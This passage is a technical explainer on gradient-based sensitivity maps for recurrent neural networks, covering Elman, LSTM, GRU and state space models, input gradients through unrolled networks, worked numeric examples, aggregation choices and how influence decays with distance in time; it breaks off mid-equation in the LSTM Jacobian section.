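# Gradient-based sensitivity maps for recurrent neural networks

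## Recurrent networks and the question a sensitivity map answers

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The sequence may be the words of a sentence, a sound recording or a series of daily prices. A sensitivity map, or saliency map, is a way to explain a single output of such a network. It scores every input at every time step by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. Researchers usually draw the sizes of these derivatives as a heatmap.

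Computing a sensitivity map takes only one forward and one backward pass, and requires only the trained network and the example in question. Because of how a recurrent network computes its output, the map shows something narrower than many readers assume.

### The recurrence

The simplest recurrent network in common use, the Elman network, updates its hidden state by a single formula, which Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, write in this form:

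$$h_t = \phi(U h_{t-1} + W x_t + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at time step $t$, a vector of $n$ numbers, and $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state, a vector of $d$ numbers. The matrix $U$ multiplies the previous state, the matrix $W$ multiplies the new input, and $b$ is a constant offset. The function $\phi$ is nonlinear and acts on each entry separately. A common choice is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which maps any number to one between −1 and 1. Training sets the values of $U$, $W$ and $b$, and the network uses the same values at every time step.

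*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) uses the sentence "I hate the movie" as one of its test cases. The network receives each word as an embedding, a learned vector of numbers that represents the word. It starts from an initial state $h_0$, usually all zeros, and combines it with the vector for "I" to get $h_1$. It then combines $h_1$ with the vector for "hate" to get $h_2$, and continues to $h_4$, which depends on all four words. An output layer turns $h_4$ into scores, for instance one for "negative" and one for "positive".

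The states $h_1$ to $h_4$ are the network's trajectory on this sentence. If "love" replaces "hate", $h_1$ stays the same, but $h_2$, $h_3$ and $h_4$ change. The trajectory varies between sentences even though the weights are the same. This matters for derivatives because a nonlinear network responds differently to the same small change at different states.

Unrolling means writing this computation as a deep network with one copy of the same layer per time step. "I hate the movie" gives four layers, and a review of a hundred words gives a hundred. Each layer receives one word and the state from the layer before it. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) explains that unrolling removes the feedback loops but requires as many copies of the neurons as there are time steps. The output stays the same. Because the unrolled network has no loops, backpropagation, the standard procedure for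 computing derivatives from the output back towards the input, applies to it as to any other deep network.

### Gated and linear variants

Elman networks have trouble with long sequences, because derivatives that pass back through many steps tend to vanish or explode. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network (LSTM) in 1997 to deal with the vanishing. It adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and three gates, which are learned factors between 0 and 1. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, give the version most common in the literature. With the letters matched to the formula above, it reads:

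$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \mathrm{sigm}(U_i h_{t-1} + W_i x_t + b_i) \\
f_t &= \mathrm{sigm}(U_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t + b_f) \\
o_t &= \mathrm{sigm}(U_o h_{t-1} + W_o x_t + b_o) \\
g_t &= \tanh(U_g h_{t-1} + W_g x_t + b_g) \\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The function sigm squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $g_t$ holds candidate content for the memory. The gates do the following:

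- The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters the cell state.
- The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state stays.
- The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state appears in the cell output $h_t$.

When an entry of $f_t$ is close to 1 and the matching entry of $i_t$ is close to 0, the corresponding entry of the cell state passes to the next step almost unchanged. An LSTM carries both $c_t$ and $h_t$ forward, so its full hidden state is the pair, although many papers call only $h_t$ the hidden state.

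The gated recurrent unit (GRU) simplifies the LSTM by merging the input and forget gates into one update gate and removing the separate cell state. It has roughly 25% fewer parameters than an LSTM of the same size, according to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), and performs comparably on many tasks. A state space model uses a linear state update, $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$, where $A$ and $B$ are either fixed or, as in the Mamba architecture, depend on the current input. Because the update is linear, hardware can process long sequences in parallel, which an Elman network or an LSTM does not allow.

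Transformers have replaced recurrent networks in much of language processing, but some large language models now use recurrent layers again. A transformer's attention layers compare every position in a text with every other, so the computation they require grows with the square of the text's length. Hybrid models keep a few attention layers and make the rest recurrent. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines twelve public hybrid models from the Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families, with between 1.2 and 397 billion parameters. In Qwen3.5, three recurrent layers precede each attention layer. According to *Priming* (2026), in hybrids with state space layers, those layers provide a memory that fades, while the attention layers provide exact recall.

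The older recurrent designs are still used where the data are measurements over time. *Data-Driven Reduced-Complexity Modeling of Fluid Flows* (2026) notes that LSTMs have become a standard choice for forecasting complex dynamical systems, including fluid flows. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) lists financial markets, weather, patient monitoring and robot control among the applications of recurrent networks. Someone who wants to know why a patient monitor raised an alarm could use a map that points to particular readings at particular times.

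### Derivatives, and what they are derivatives of

The derivative of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes as the input changes. If the derivative is 0.3, raising the input by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.003. A negative derivative means the output falls when the input rises.

When the output and the input are both vectors, each pair of entries has its own derivative, and the Jacobian is the table of these derivatives. The Jacobian of $h_4$ with respect to $x_2$ has $d$ rows and $n$ columns, and its entries measure how each entry of the final state responds to each entry of the vector for "hate". Dobson and Ragni place such Jacobians side by side, one per time step, to study how a whole input sequence influences the state.

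A sensitivity map needs less than that. It concerns one number, the target score $S$, for example the score for the class "negative". Each input vector then has just $n$ derivatives, and the map is the collection

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}, \; \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}, \; \dots, \; \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_T}$$

where $T$ is the length of the sequence. Li and colleagues used embeddings of 60 numbers, so their map of "I hate the movie" has 240 entries, and they plotted the absolute value of every one. Arras and colleagues instead add up the squared derivatives of each word, which gives one figure per word. Both choices discard the sign.

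Training also uses derivatives, which are easy to confuse with those in a sensitivity map. The training algorithm differentiates the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct answer, with respect to the weights $U$, $W$ and $b$. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the network uses the same weights at every time step, the weight gradient is a sum over all the steps and does not give each word a separate score.

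An explanation uses the derivatives of the target score with respect to the inputs $x_1$ to $x_T$, kept separate for each time step, while the weights stay fixed. *Multi-Dimensional Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, Fernández and Schmidhuber, 2007) uses derivatives for both training and analysis. It trains the network using the gradient with respect to the weights, and later computes a matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs to see how much context the trained network responds to.

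### Where the maps came from

Ranking inputs by partial derivatives is older than deep learning; Arras and colleagues cite an example from 1995. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues gave the method its general form for explaining single decisions in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009). For a classifier with two classes, they defined the explanation of a decision as the gradient of the predicted class probability at the data point. Earlier methods mostly ranked features once for a whole data set.

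Their drug-discovery experiment shows that local gradients can reveal exceptions that a single feature ranking for all compounds would hide. The classifier predicted whether a chemical compound causes mutations. Compounds that contain an epoxide, a small reactive ring, tended to have positive gradients for that feature, which fits its reputation as toxic. But almost all the steroids with an epoxide had gradients just below zero. Chemists already knew that steroids are immune to this effect, but the classifier could only have learned it from its training data.

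Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to deep image classifiers. They started from a linear model, in which the score of a class is $S(I) = w^\top I + b$ for an image $I$, and the size of each entry of $w$ shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image $I_0$, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score at $I_0$. The pixels with large derivatives are therefore those that need to change least to affect the score most.

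They also used the maps to locate objects, with a network that had never seen a bounding box in training, and reached a 46.4% error rate in a 2013 localisation challenge, against 29.9% for the winner. The maps therefore carry information about where the object is, but a localisation score cannot establish whether they show what the network relied on.

Li and colleagues applied the approach from vision to recurrent networks for sentiment analysis. They trained a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences labelled for sentiment. A bidirectional LSTM runs one LSTM forwards over the sentence and another backwards. On "I hate the movie", the maps for all three networks had high values at "hate". The LSTM's map was more sharply focused than the simple network's, and the bidirectional LSTM's map had values near zero at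 the other words.

Graves and colleagues had drawn a sensitivity map for a recurrent network eight years earlier. Their network labelled each pixel of a handwritten digit, and the map for a single output pixel showed that the output responded to context from across the entire image, especially the outline of the digit. *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) contains the same kind of heatmap for speech, showing how sensitive one output probability is to each point of the input spectrogram.

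These works do not all differentiate the same quantity. Baehrens and colleagues use a class probability. Simonyan and colleagues use the raw class score, before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. When they generated images to maximise a class, they avoided the probability because it can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. Li and colleagues define their map with the class score but describe the plotted values as derivatives of the loss. A heatmap is therefore ambiguous unless we know which quantity was differentiated.

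### Three questions

A sensitivity map shows how the output would change if an input changed slightly. Readers often misread it as showing which inputs the network used or what would happen if an input were removed.

Even in a linear model with no hidden state, the input with the largest derivative may not be the one that contributes most to the score. Let the score be $S = 2x_1 + 5x_2$, with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 0$. The derivatives are 2 and 5, so the map ranks $x_2$ first. Yet the whole score of 6 comes from $x_1$. Setting $x_1$ to zero would reduce the score to zero, while setting $x_2$ to zero would change nothing because it is already zero. The map correctly describes the effect of small changes in the inputs, but it is a poor guide to how much each input contributes to the score or what removing it would do.

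Baehrens and colleagues explained a prediction by describing the effect of moving the data point locally, and they explicitly contrasted this with methods that omit a feature and record how the prediction changes. They also constructed a case in which the gradient is uninformative. Three clusters of points lie along a horizontal line, and the middle cluster belongs to a different class from the outer two. Only the horizontal position matters for the classification. But the class probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so its derivative there is zero in every direction, including the horizontal one.

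In text, a slight change to the vector for "hate" generally produces a point in the embedding space that corresponds to no word. But a reader who asks about the role of "hate" probably wants to know what would happen if the word were removed or replaced with "like". Those are large changes, and the derivative alone does not determine their effect.

Li and colleagues observed this gap in a real recurrent network. For the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simple network's map highlighted only the second clause. Yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, and it confidently labelled "though the plot is interesting" positive when given that clause alone. The negative classification must therefore have depended on "I hate the movie", so the low values there did not mean that the network had lost track of the first clause. One sentence and one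 small network are little evidence of how often such cases occur, but a single case is enough to refute the rule that a low value means an unused input.

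## Computing the input gradient through an unrolled network

An early word can affect the output only through all the hidden states that follow it. Its derivative therefore has to take in every one of those states, and backpropagation does this by going through the unrolled network in reverse. For a classifier that reads a whole sequence before it answers, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network forward on $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and store the hidden states.
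2. Choose a target score $S$, computed from the last state $h_T$.
3. Differentiate $S$ with respect to $h_T$, then go back one time step at a time, each time turning the derivative with respect to $h_t$ into the derivative with respect to $h_{t-1}$.
4. At each time step on the way back, read off the derivative with respect to $x_t$.

*Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) points out that the backward pass for the input gradient starts from the prediction, rather than from the loss as in training.

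### The chain of Jacobians

Written out, the derivative for the input at step $t$ is a product:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T}\,\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\,\frac{\partial h_{T-1}}{\partial h_{T-2}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

The rightmost factor measures how the state at step $t$ responds to that step's input. Each middle factor is a Jacobian that measures how one state responds to the previous state, and the leftmost factor measures how the target score responds to the final state. The last input, $x_T$, has no middle factors, while the first word of a hundred-word review has 99.

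For the Elman network with tanh, the factors are

$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}} = \mathrm{diag}(1 - h_i^2)\,U, \qquad \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t} = \mathrm{diag}(1 - h_t^2)\,W$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(1 - h_i^2)$ is a matrix with the slopes of the tanh function on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix $U$ is the same at every step, but the slopes depend on the states. This is why the forward pass has to store the states, and why the same weights give different maps for different sentences. The formula also holds for an LSTM if $h_t$ stands for the cell state and the cell output together. The Jacobians then include the effect of an input on the gates as well as its effect on the content of the memory. How large the product becomes over many steps is the subject of the next section.

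In practice the computer never multiplies the Jacobians together. It carries back a single row of $d$ numbers, $g_t = \partial S / \partial h_t$, and at each step computes

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} = g_t\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}, \qquad g_{t-1} = g_t\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}$$

With 1,000 hidden units, multiplying a row by a matrix takes about a million multiplications. Multiplying two full matrices takes about a billion.

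Repeated words can cause errors because every occurrence of a word uses the same row of the embedding table. In "I hate the movie that I saw last night", the derivative with respect to the row for "I" is the sum over both occurrences. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) therefore copies the embedding for each occurrence to keep the gradients separate.

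### A three-step example

A network with one hidden unit is small enough to work through by hand. Let $h_t = \tanh(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with $h_0 = 0$. The inputs are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3, and the target score is the final state $h_3$.

| Step $t$ | Input $x_t$ | State $h_t$ | Slope $1 - h_t^2$ | Derivative $\partial h_3/\partial x_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.786 | 0.178 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.031 | 0.999 | 0.453 |
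| 3 | 0.3 | 0.305 | 0.907 | 0.907 |

The forward pass fills in the states from top to bottom, and the backward pass fills in the last column from bottom to top. The input $x_3$ enters the last state directly, so the derivative with respect to $x_3$ is the slope there, 0.907. For $x_2$, the backward pass multiplies this value by the recurrent weight 0.5 and the slope at step 2, which gives 0.907 × 0.5 × 0.999 = 0.453. For $x_1$, it multiplies again by the recurrent weight and by the slope at step 1, which gives 0.453 × 0.5 × 0.786 = 0.178.

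Running the network again confirms the last number. When $x_1$ falls from 0.50 to 0.49, $h_3$ falls by 0.00179, compared with the 0.00178 that the derivative predicts.

The linear prediction is less accurate for larger changes. Setting $x_1$ to zero changes it by 0.5, so the predicted fall in $h_3$ is 0.5 × 0.178 = 0.089. The actual fall is 0.107, a fifth more. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises $h_3$ by 0.086, compared with a predicted 0.091. Removing $x_1$ therefore changes $h_3$ more than removing $x_2$, even though the derivative for $x_2$ is about two and a half times as large. The predictions are off because the backward pass uses the slopes from the original run, and those slopes change when the input does.

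### Which number to differentiate

The procedure leaves the target score open. For a classifier the usual candidates are the raw class score, the class probability and the loss. With two classes and a single score $S$, the probability is $p = \mathrm{sigm}(S)$ and the loss for the predicted class is $-\log p$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_t} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t}, \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial x_t} = -(1-p)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t}$$

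The factor in front is the same for every word, so all three targets produce the same pattern within a sentence, apart from the sign, but their scales differ greatly. When the network is 99% confident, the derivatives of the probability and the loss are about a hundredth the size of the derivative of the score.

This answers part of a question that Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, said nobody had measured. They listed six variants of the gradient map for a bidirectional LSTM and for BERT, a transformer. Each variant uses the gradient of either the score or the probability, and combines the entries of a word vector in one of three ways. Because their classifiers had two classes and a sigmoid output, the choice between score and probability cannot change how the plain gradient ranks the words in a text. Any difference between the six plain-gradient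 rankings must therefore come from how the entries are combined.

Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, used a convolutional network, not a recurrent one, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inverted the predicted label, computed the loss as if the inverted label were the truth, and differentiated that loss. They said they chose this label because it induces the greatest loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, it also changes the factor from $1-p$ to $p$, so the derivatives stay large when the network is confident.

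With more than two classes, the pattern can change too. The derivative of the probability of class $c$ is then

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_t} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_t} - \sum_k P_k\,\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_t}\right)$$

where the sum runs over all classes. A word that raises every class score equally has a large derivative in a map of the class score and a derivative of zero in a map of the probability. The networks of Li and colleagues could tell "very negative" from "negative", so the mismatch between the score in their definition and the loss in their plots may affect more than the scale.

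For a language model, the target is usually the score of one particular next word. That score reflects several kinds of evidence. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, give the example of "vote" following "At the polling station people". The word "people" makes the verb plural, while "polling station" makes voting a likely activity. To isolate the grammar, they replaced the final layer of their language models, including a three-layer LSTM, with a new layer trained to predict only whether the verb is singular or plural. The derivative of that output leaves out evidence that affects only the choice of verb.

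Many recurrent networks produce an output at every time step, so the input gradient also depends on which steps the target includes. In the three-step example, the derivatives of $h_2$ are 0.393 for $x_1$, 0.999 for $x_2$ and exactly zero for $x_3$, which enters after $h_2$ has been computed. If the target is the sum $h_1 + h_2 + h_3$, the backward pass adds a new contribution at each step, and the derivatives are 1.357, 1.452 and 0.907. The last input now has the smallest derivative, although it had the largest when the target was $h_3$ in the same run. This is partly because $x_1$ can affect all three terms of the sum and $x_3$ only one.

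Explaining a whole output text requires combining many predictions into one number. *GBC* (2026), which studies systems of several language-model agents, multiplies the probabilities of all the words in one agent's output and differentiates the product with respect to the text that agent received from another agent. The product is tiny for a long text, so its raw gradients are hard to compare between texts of different lengths.

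### From many derivatives to one colour

A heatmap with one colour per word needs a rule for combining the derivatives for the separate entries of a word vector. The rule can decide which word comes out on top. Suppose three words have two-number embeddings and the following derivatives:

| Derivatives | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares | Largest absolute value | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
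| Word A: (2, 2) | 4 | 8 | 2 | **4** |
| Word B: (3, 0) | 3 | 9 | **3** | 3 |
| Word C: (2.5, −2.5) | **5** | **12.5** | 2.5 | 0 |

The four rules give four different rankings, and all are in use. Li and colleagues averaged the absolute values in one of their experiments, which ranks words the same way as summing them. Arras and colleagues summed the squares. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value across the colour channels of each pixel. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) considers both the plain sum and the sum of squares.

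The sum of squares has the clearest meaning. Its square root, the L2 norm, is the fastest rate at which the target score can change as the word vector moves in any direction. The plain sum is the rate of change when every entry of the vector rises by the same amount, a direction with no special significance in an embedding space. Large derivatives can also cancel in the plain sum, as they do for word C.

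Another option is to multiply each derivative by the corresponding entry of the word vector before summing, a method called gradient times input, which a later section covers. Bastings and colleagues show that its scores can differ greatly from those given by a norm. In a film review classified by BERT, the word "eastwood" had the highest score by the L2 norm of the gradient and the lowest by gradient times input. Someone checking whether the classifier relied on actors' names would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two maps.

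Taking absolute values or squares also removes the sign, and *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) notes that this loses the direction of a contribution. The sign is worth keeping for a sensor reading such as blood pressure, because it shows a doctor whether a higher value would raise or lower the alarm score. It means little for a single entry of a word vector, since an increase in entry 17, for example, has no interpretation. Squaring also gives the largest values a larger share of the total. In the three-step example, $x_3$ has 59% of the total with absolute values and 78% with squares.

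The derivative with respect to a measurement depends on the measurement's unit. If a network takes temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the derivative is five ninths of what it would be in degrees Celsius, even though the patient and the prediction are the same. Comparing the derivatives with respect to temperature and blood pressure makes sense only after putting both inputs on a common scale, such as units of their standard deviations.

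The last choice is the colour scale. Plotting software commonly divides a map by its largest value, so the brightest cell is always 1. A map whose largest derivative is 0.9 then looks the same as one whose largest derivative is 0.000009. This hides the difference in scale between score and probability. Readers can compare the maps of two sentences only if both use the same scale or the author prints the largest value next to each map.

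### When outputs become inputs

So far the inputs have come from outside the network. A network that writes text or forecasts several days ahead produces some of its own inputs, because each word it chooses or value it predicts becomes the input at the next step. In this process, called a rollout, "the derivative with respect to $x_1$" has two possible meanings.

Suppose the same one-unit network receives $x_1 = 0.5$ and then its own output as the second input, so that $x_2 = h_1 = 0.462$. The target is $h_2 = 0.600$. If $x_2$ is held fixed, $x_1$ affects $h_2$ only through the hidden state, and the derivative of $h_2$ with respect to $x_1$ is 0.640 × 0.5 × 0.786 = 0.252. If $x_2$ changes with $h_1$, there is a second path, from $x_1$ to $h_1$ to $x_2$ to $h_2$, and the derivative is 0.640 × (0.5 + 1) × 0.786 = 0.755, three times as large.

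Both numbers are correct. The smaller one is the network's sensitivity to the first measurement in a given record, where the network's earlier outputs count as separate inputs with their own derivatives. The larger one is how much the forecast would shift if the first measurement had been slightly different and the earlier outputs had changed with it. A forecaster who wants to know how an error in today's temperature reading would affect next week's prediction needs the larger one.

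With text, the second path is not available. The network computes a score for every word in its vocabulary, and a separate rule selects one word as the next input, for example the one with the highest score. Suppose "good" scores 2.0 and "fine" scores 1.9. After a small change in an earlier input, "good" still has the highest score, so the next input stays the same and the derivative through this path is zero. A somewhat larger change gives "fine" the highest score, which may change the whole continuation. The derivative does not exist at the point where the selection switches from one word to the other.

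Random sampling does not solve this problem, because if the random numbers stay the same, the sampled word still remains constant until it suddenly changes. The word probabilities vary smoothly, so the average score over many sampled texts has a derivative, but backpropagation through a single text does not compute it. With or without sampling, the software returns the derivative with the earlier words held fixed, usually without a warning.

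The gradient is also cut when a network sends an action to an environment. For example, a robot's network may send a command to a simulator and receive the next camera image. Unless the simulator provides derivatives, the backward pass stops at that image.

How to read a published map depends on whether it holds earlier outputs fixed. Li and colleagues trained an LSTM to read a sentence and reproduce it word by word, and they drew a separate map for each output word, counting the words already produced as inputs. Most maps highlighted the matching region of the source sentence, but the source's influence faded as the output grew longer. When the network had to produce "boring", the words it had just produced, "plot" and "is", had more weight than "boring" in the source. Li and colleagues concluded that the source gradually gives way to the language model. But the network had produced "plot"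 because "plot" was in the source, and a map that holds earlier outputs fixed assigns none of that influence to the source, so the result concerns only the direct path from the source to each output word.

In *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a planner that sees a picture once, such as a maze, and then outputs a sequence of moves. A large vision-language model selects each move with the help of a GRU's hidden state, and the selected move is the GRU's only new input. To explain a move, they differentiate its score before it is converted into a probability. They hold the selected move fixed and stop the gradient from flowing back through the hidden state. Their map is related to the sensitivity map, but it takes derivatives with respect to the model's attention to each part of the picture, multiplies them by that attention, and keeps only the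 positive products.

In one task, the planner has to pick up a printer and put it down on a table. The maps emphasise the printer before the pick-up and the table afterwards. The picture and the instruction stay the same, so the shift must come from the hidden state, which the earlier moves have updated. Those moves receive no score in the maps because the calculation cuts the path back to them. Xiao and colleagues state that the maps are conditional on the stored state. They also normalise the colours separately at each step, so a reader can compare regions within one panel but not the overall importance of the picture between steps.

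### Time and memory

Arras and colleagues estimate that the forward and backward passes together take about $2T$ steps for a sequence of length $T$, compared with $T^2$ for occlusion, which needs a new run for every word it removes. For a hundred words, that is about 200 steps compared with 10,000. The $2T$ estimate is for one target score. Separate maps for twenty output words take twenty backward passes, although they can share the forward pass.

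Memory is the tighter limit, because the backward pass needs the stored values from every time step. An LSTM layer with 1,000 units stores six vectors at each step: three gates, the candidate, the cell state and the cell output. At four bytes per number, this is 24 kilobytes per step, or 2.4 megabytes for 100 words and 2.4 gigabytes for 100,000 steps.

Checkpointing saves memory by storing only some of the states and recomputing the others during the backward pass. Truncation saves memory by stopping the backward pass after a fixed number of steps. It is common in training, but in a sensitivity map it assigns zero to every input before the cutoff, even if that input influenced the output.

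A preprint of December 2025 claims to remove the limit for state space models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Memory Wall*, report exact input derivatives on a synthetic sequence of 128,000 steps, with a memory overhead for differentiation that does not grow with length. Their method runs forwards. It starts with a small change to the input, written $\delta$, and follows its effect on the state $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + b_t$, where $b_t$ is the contribution of the current input:

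$$\delta h_t = A_t\,\delta h_{t-1} + (\delta A_t)\,h_{t-1} + \delta b_t$$

The middle term appears because Mamba's coefficients $A_t$ depend on the input. Each step needs only the previous state and the previous disturbance, so the program can discard everything older. In the three-step example, a forward calculation for $x_1$ produces 0.786, then 0.393, then 0.178, the same answer as the backward pass.

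The experiment followed a single tiny disturbance, placed at step 100,000, and did not compute a full sensitivity map. A forward run gives the effect of one disturbance on every later output, whereas a sensitivity map needs the effect of every input on one output. Building the map from forward runs would take a separate run for each entry of each input, or at least 128,000 runs for a sequence of 128,000 steps.

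The constant memory also excludes the input and output arrays. For a layer of width 256, Wang and colleagues measured memory growth of 33 megabytes per 10,000 steps, compared with 1,030 megabytes for ordinary backpropagation. In another of their tests, their method used only about 21% less memory than backpropagation at 20,000 steps, and it used more at 1,000 steps. They attribute this to test code that kept full trajectories for comparison.

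The method also does not extend to LSTMs and GRUs, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. In a state space model with diagonal $A_t$, each entry of the state evolves separately, so the forward calculation takes little compute. LSTMs and GRUs mix all the entries at every step and pass them through tanh.

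## How influence shrinks or grows with distance in time

In the three-step example, the recurrent weight of 0.5 cuts the derivative by at least half with each step back. Over a hundred steps, repeated multiplication can make a derivative practically zero or enormous.

Training partly hides this effect because the weight gradient is summed over time steps, so recent steps can keep it large even when the contributions of distant steps have vanished. A sensitivity map shows each step separately, so any decay or growth is visible in the heatmap.

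### A bound on distant influence

The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and it equals the matrix's largest singular value. A product of matrices can stretch a vector by at most the product of their norms. Suppose that every Jacobian $\partial h_i/\partial h_{i-1}$ has norm at most $r$. For an input $k$ steps before the end, the chain of Jacobians then gives

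$$\left\|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{T-k}}\right\| \;\le\; \left\|\frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T}\right\| \, r^k \, \left\|\frac{\partial h_{T-k}}{\partial x_{T-k}}\right\| \;\le\; C\,r^k$$

where $C$ is a constant that covers the two outer factors. In the three-step example, $r$ is 0.5 and $C$ is 1. The bound is 0.5 for the second input and 0.25 for the first, compared with actual derivatives of 0.453 and 0.178.

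In an Elman network with tanh units, the slope of the activation function never exceeds 1, so the norm of each Jacobian is at most the largest singular value of $U$. If that value is below 1, the influence of an input shrinks exponentially with distance in time, whatever the input sequence. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so with sigmoid units the same happens if the largest singular value is below 4.

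This condition is sufficient for the derivative to vanish. It also means that the derivative can grow exponentially only if the largest singular value is above 1 for tanh, or above 4 for sigmoid. Hochreiter analysed the problem in his 1991 diploma thesis, and Bengio, Simard and Frasconi described it in 1994. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) extended the 1994 derivation from a single hidden unit to a whole layer.

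When the largest singular value is above the threshold, the derivative can either grow or shrink with distance in time. For example, suppose a one-unit tanh network has a recurrent weight of 2. If the inputs hold the state at 0, the slope is 1 and each step back doubles the derivative, making it about a million times larger after 20 steps. If the inputs hold the state at 0.9, the slope is 0.19, so with the same weight each step multiplies the derivative by 0.38, leaving about four billionths of it after 20 steps. With several units, the derivative grows only if the target score also depends on a direction in which disturbances grow. If the score depends only on directions in which they shrink, its derivative vanishes, even though other scores from the same network may have exploding derivatives.

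Pascanu and colleagues word their condition in terms of the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it does not turn. For a linear network this is correct over long distances, because the chain of Jacobians is simply a power of $U$. But for a nonlinear network their proof relies on the norm, and *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) accordingly uses the largest singular value. A small example shows why this matters:

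$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -4 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues of this matrix are 0, and its square is the zero matrix, so in a linear network a disturbance of the state would disappear after two steps. Now suppose the network uses tanh, and its inputs keep the first unit where the slope is 1 and the second near saturation, where the slope is 0.1. Each Jacobian then has an eigenvalue of 1.8, and the product over ten steps can stretch a vector almost 900-fold. Based on the eigenvalues of $U$, we would have expected the disturbance to vanish. The correct condition uses the largest singular value of $U$, which is 5, so it does not guarantee vanishing.

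### The average rate along a trajectory

The bound uses the largest factor for every step. In a one-unit network whose steps multiply the derivative alternately by 1.5 and 0.5, the largest factor is 1.5, so the bound after 100 steps is about $4 \times 10^{17}$. But each pair of steps multiplies the derivative by 0.75, so after 100 steps less than a millionth of it remains.

The Lyapunov exponent measures the average rate instead. If $v$ is a small disturbance of the state at step $t$, and $J_i$ is the Jacobian $\partial h_i/\partial h_{i-1}$ at the states that the network actually passes through, the exponent is

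$$\lambda = \lim_{k\to\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\ln \left\| J_{t+k} \cdots J_{t+2}\,J_{t+1}\,v \right\|$$

when this limit exists. A negative exponent means that disturbances shrink on average, and a positive one means that they grow. In the alternating network, $\lambda$ is half the logarithm of 0.75, or −0.144, which corresponds to a factor of 0.866 per step.

A network with $d$ hidden units has up to $d$ different exponents, each for a different direction of disturbance. Almost any disturbance eventually grows or shrinks at the rate given by the largest exponent, because the part of it in the corresponding direction outgrows the rest. If the largest exponent is positive and the states stay bounded, the network is usually chaotic, which the next section covers.

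Real sequences are finite, so the average covers only the available steps. In the three-step example, the derivative shrinks to 0.227 between $h_1$ and $h_3$, an average factor of 0.476 per step. A different input sequence would give different slopes and so a different rate.

An average can also hide a sudden change. Suppose one step out of a hundred multiplies the derivative by 0.001 because the unit is saturated there. This lowers the average exponent by only 0.07, but it makes the derivative of every earlier input a thousand times smaller. The heatmap then has a sharp edge at that step.

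Even when influence decays steadily, a heatmap soon can't show it. If influence falls by 10% per step and the last input is the brightest, an input 44 steps back has less than 1% of the last input's influence. With 256 shades on a linear scale, every input 60 or more steps back has the same shade as zero. A logarithmic scale would show this decay as a straight line with slope $\lambda$. A later section covers whether the network still uses these faded inputs.

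### The LSTM: a direct path and many indirect ones

The Jacobian of an LSTM has to describe how the cell state and cell output together respond to their previous values. Differentiating the LSTM equations gives four blocks:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\delta c_t\\ \delta h_t\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}F_t & K_t\\ D_tF_t & D_tK_t+L_t\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\delta c_{t-1}\\ \delta h_{t-1}\end{pmatrix}$$

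Here $\delta$ marks a small change, and the blocks consist of

$$
\begin{aligned}
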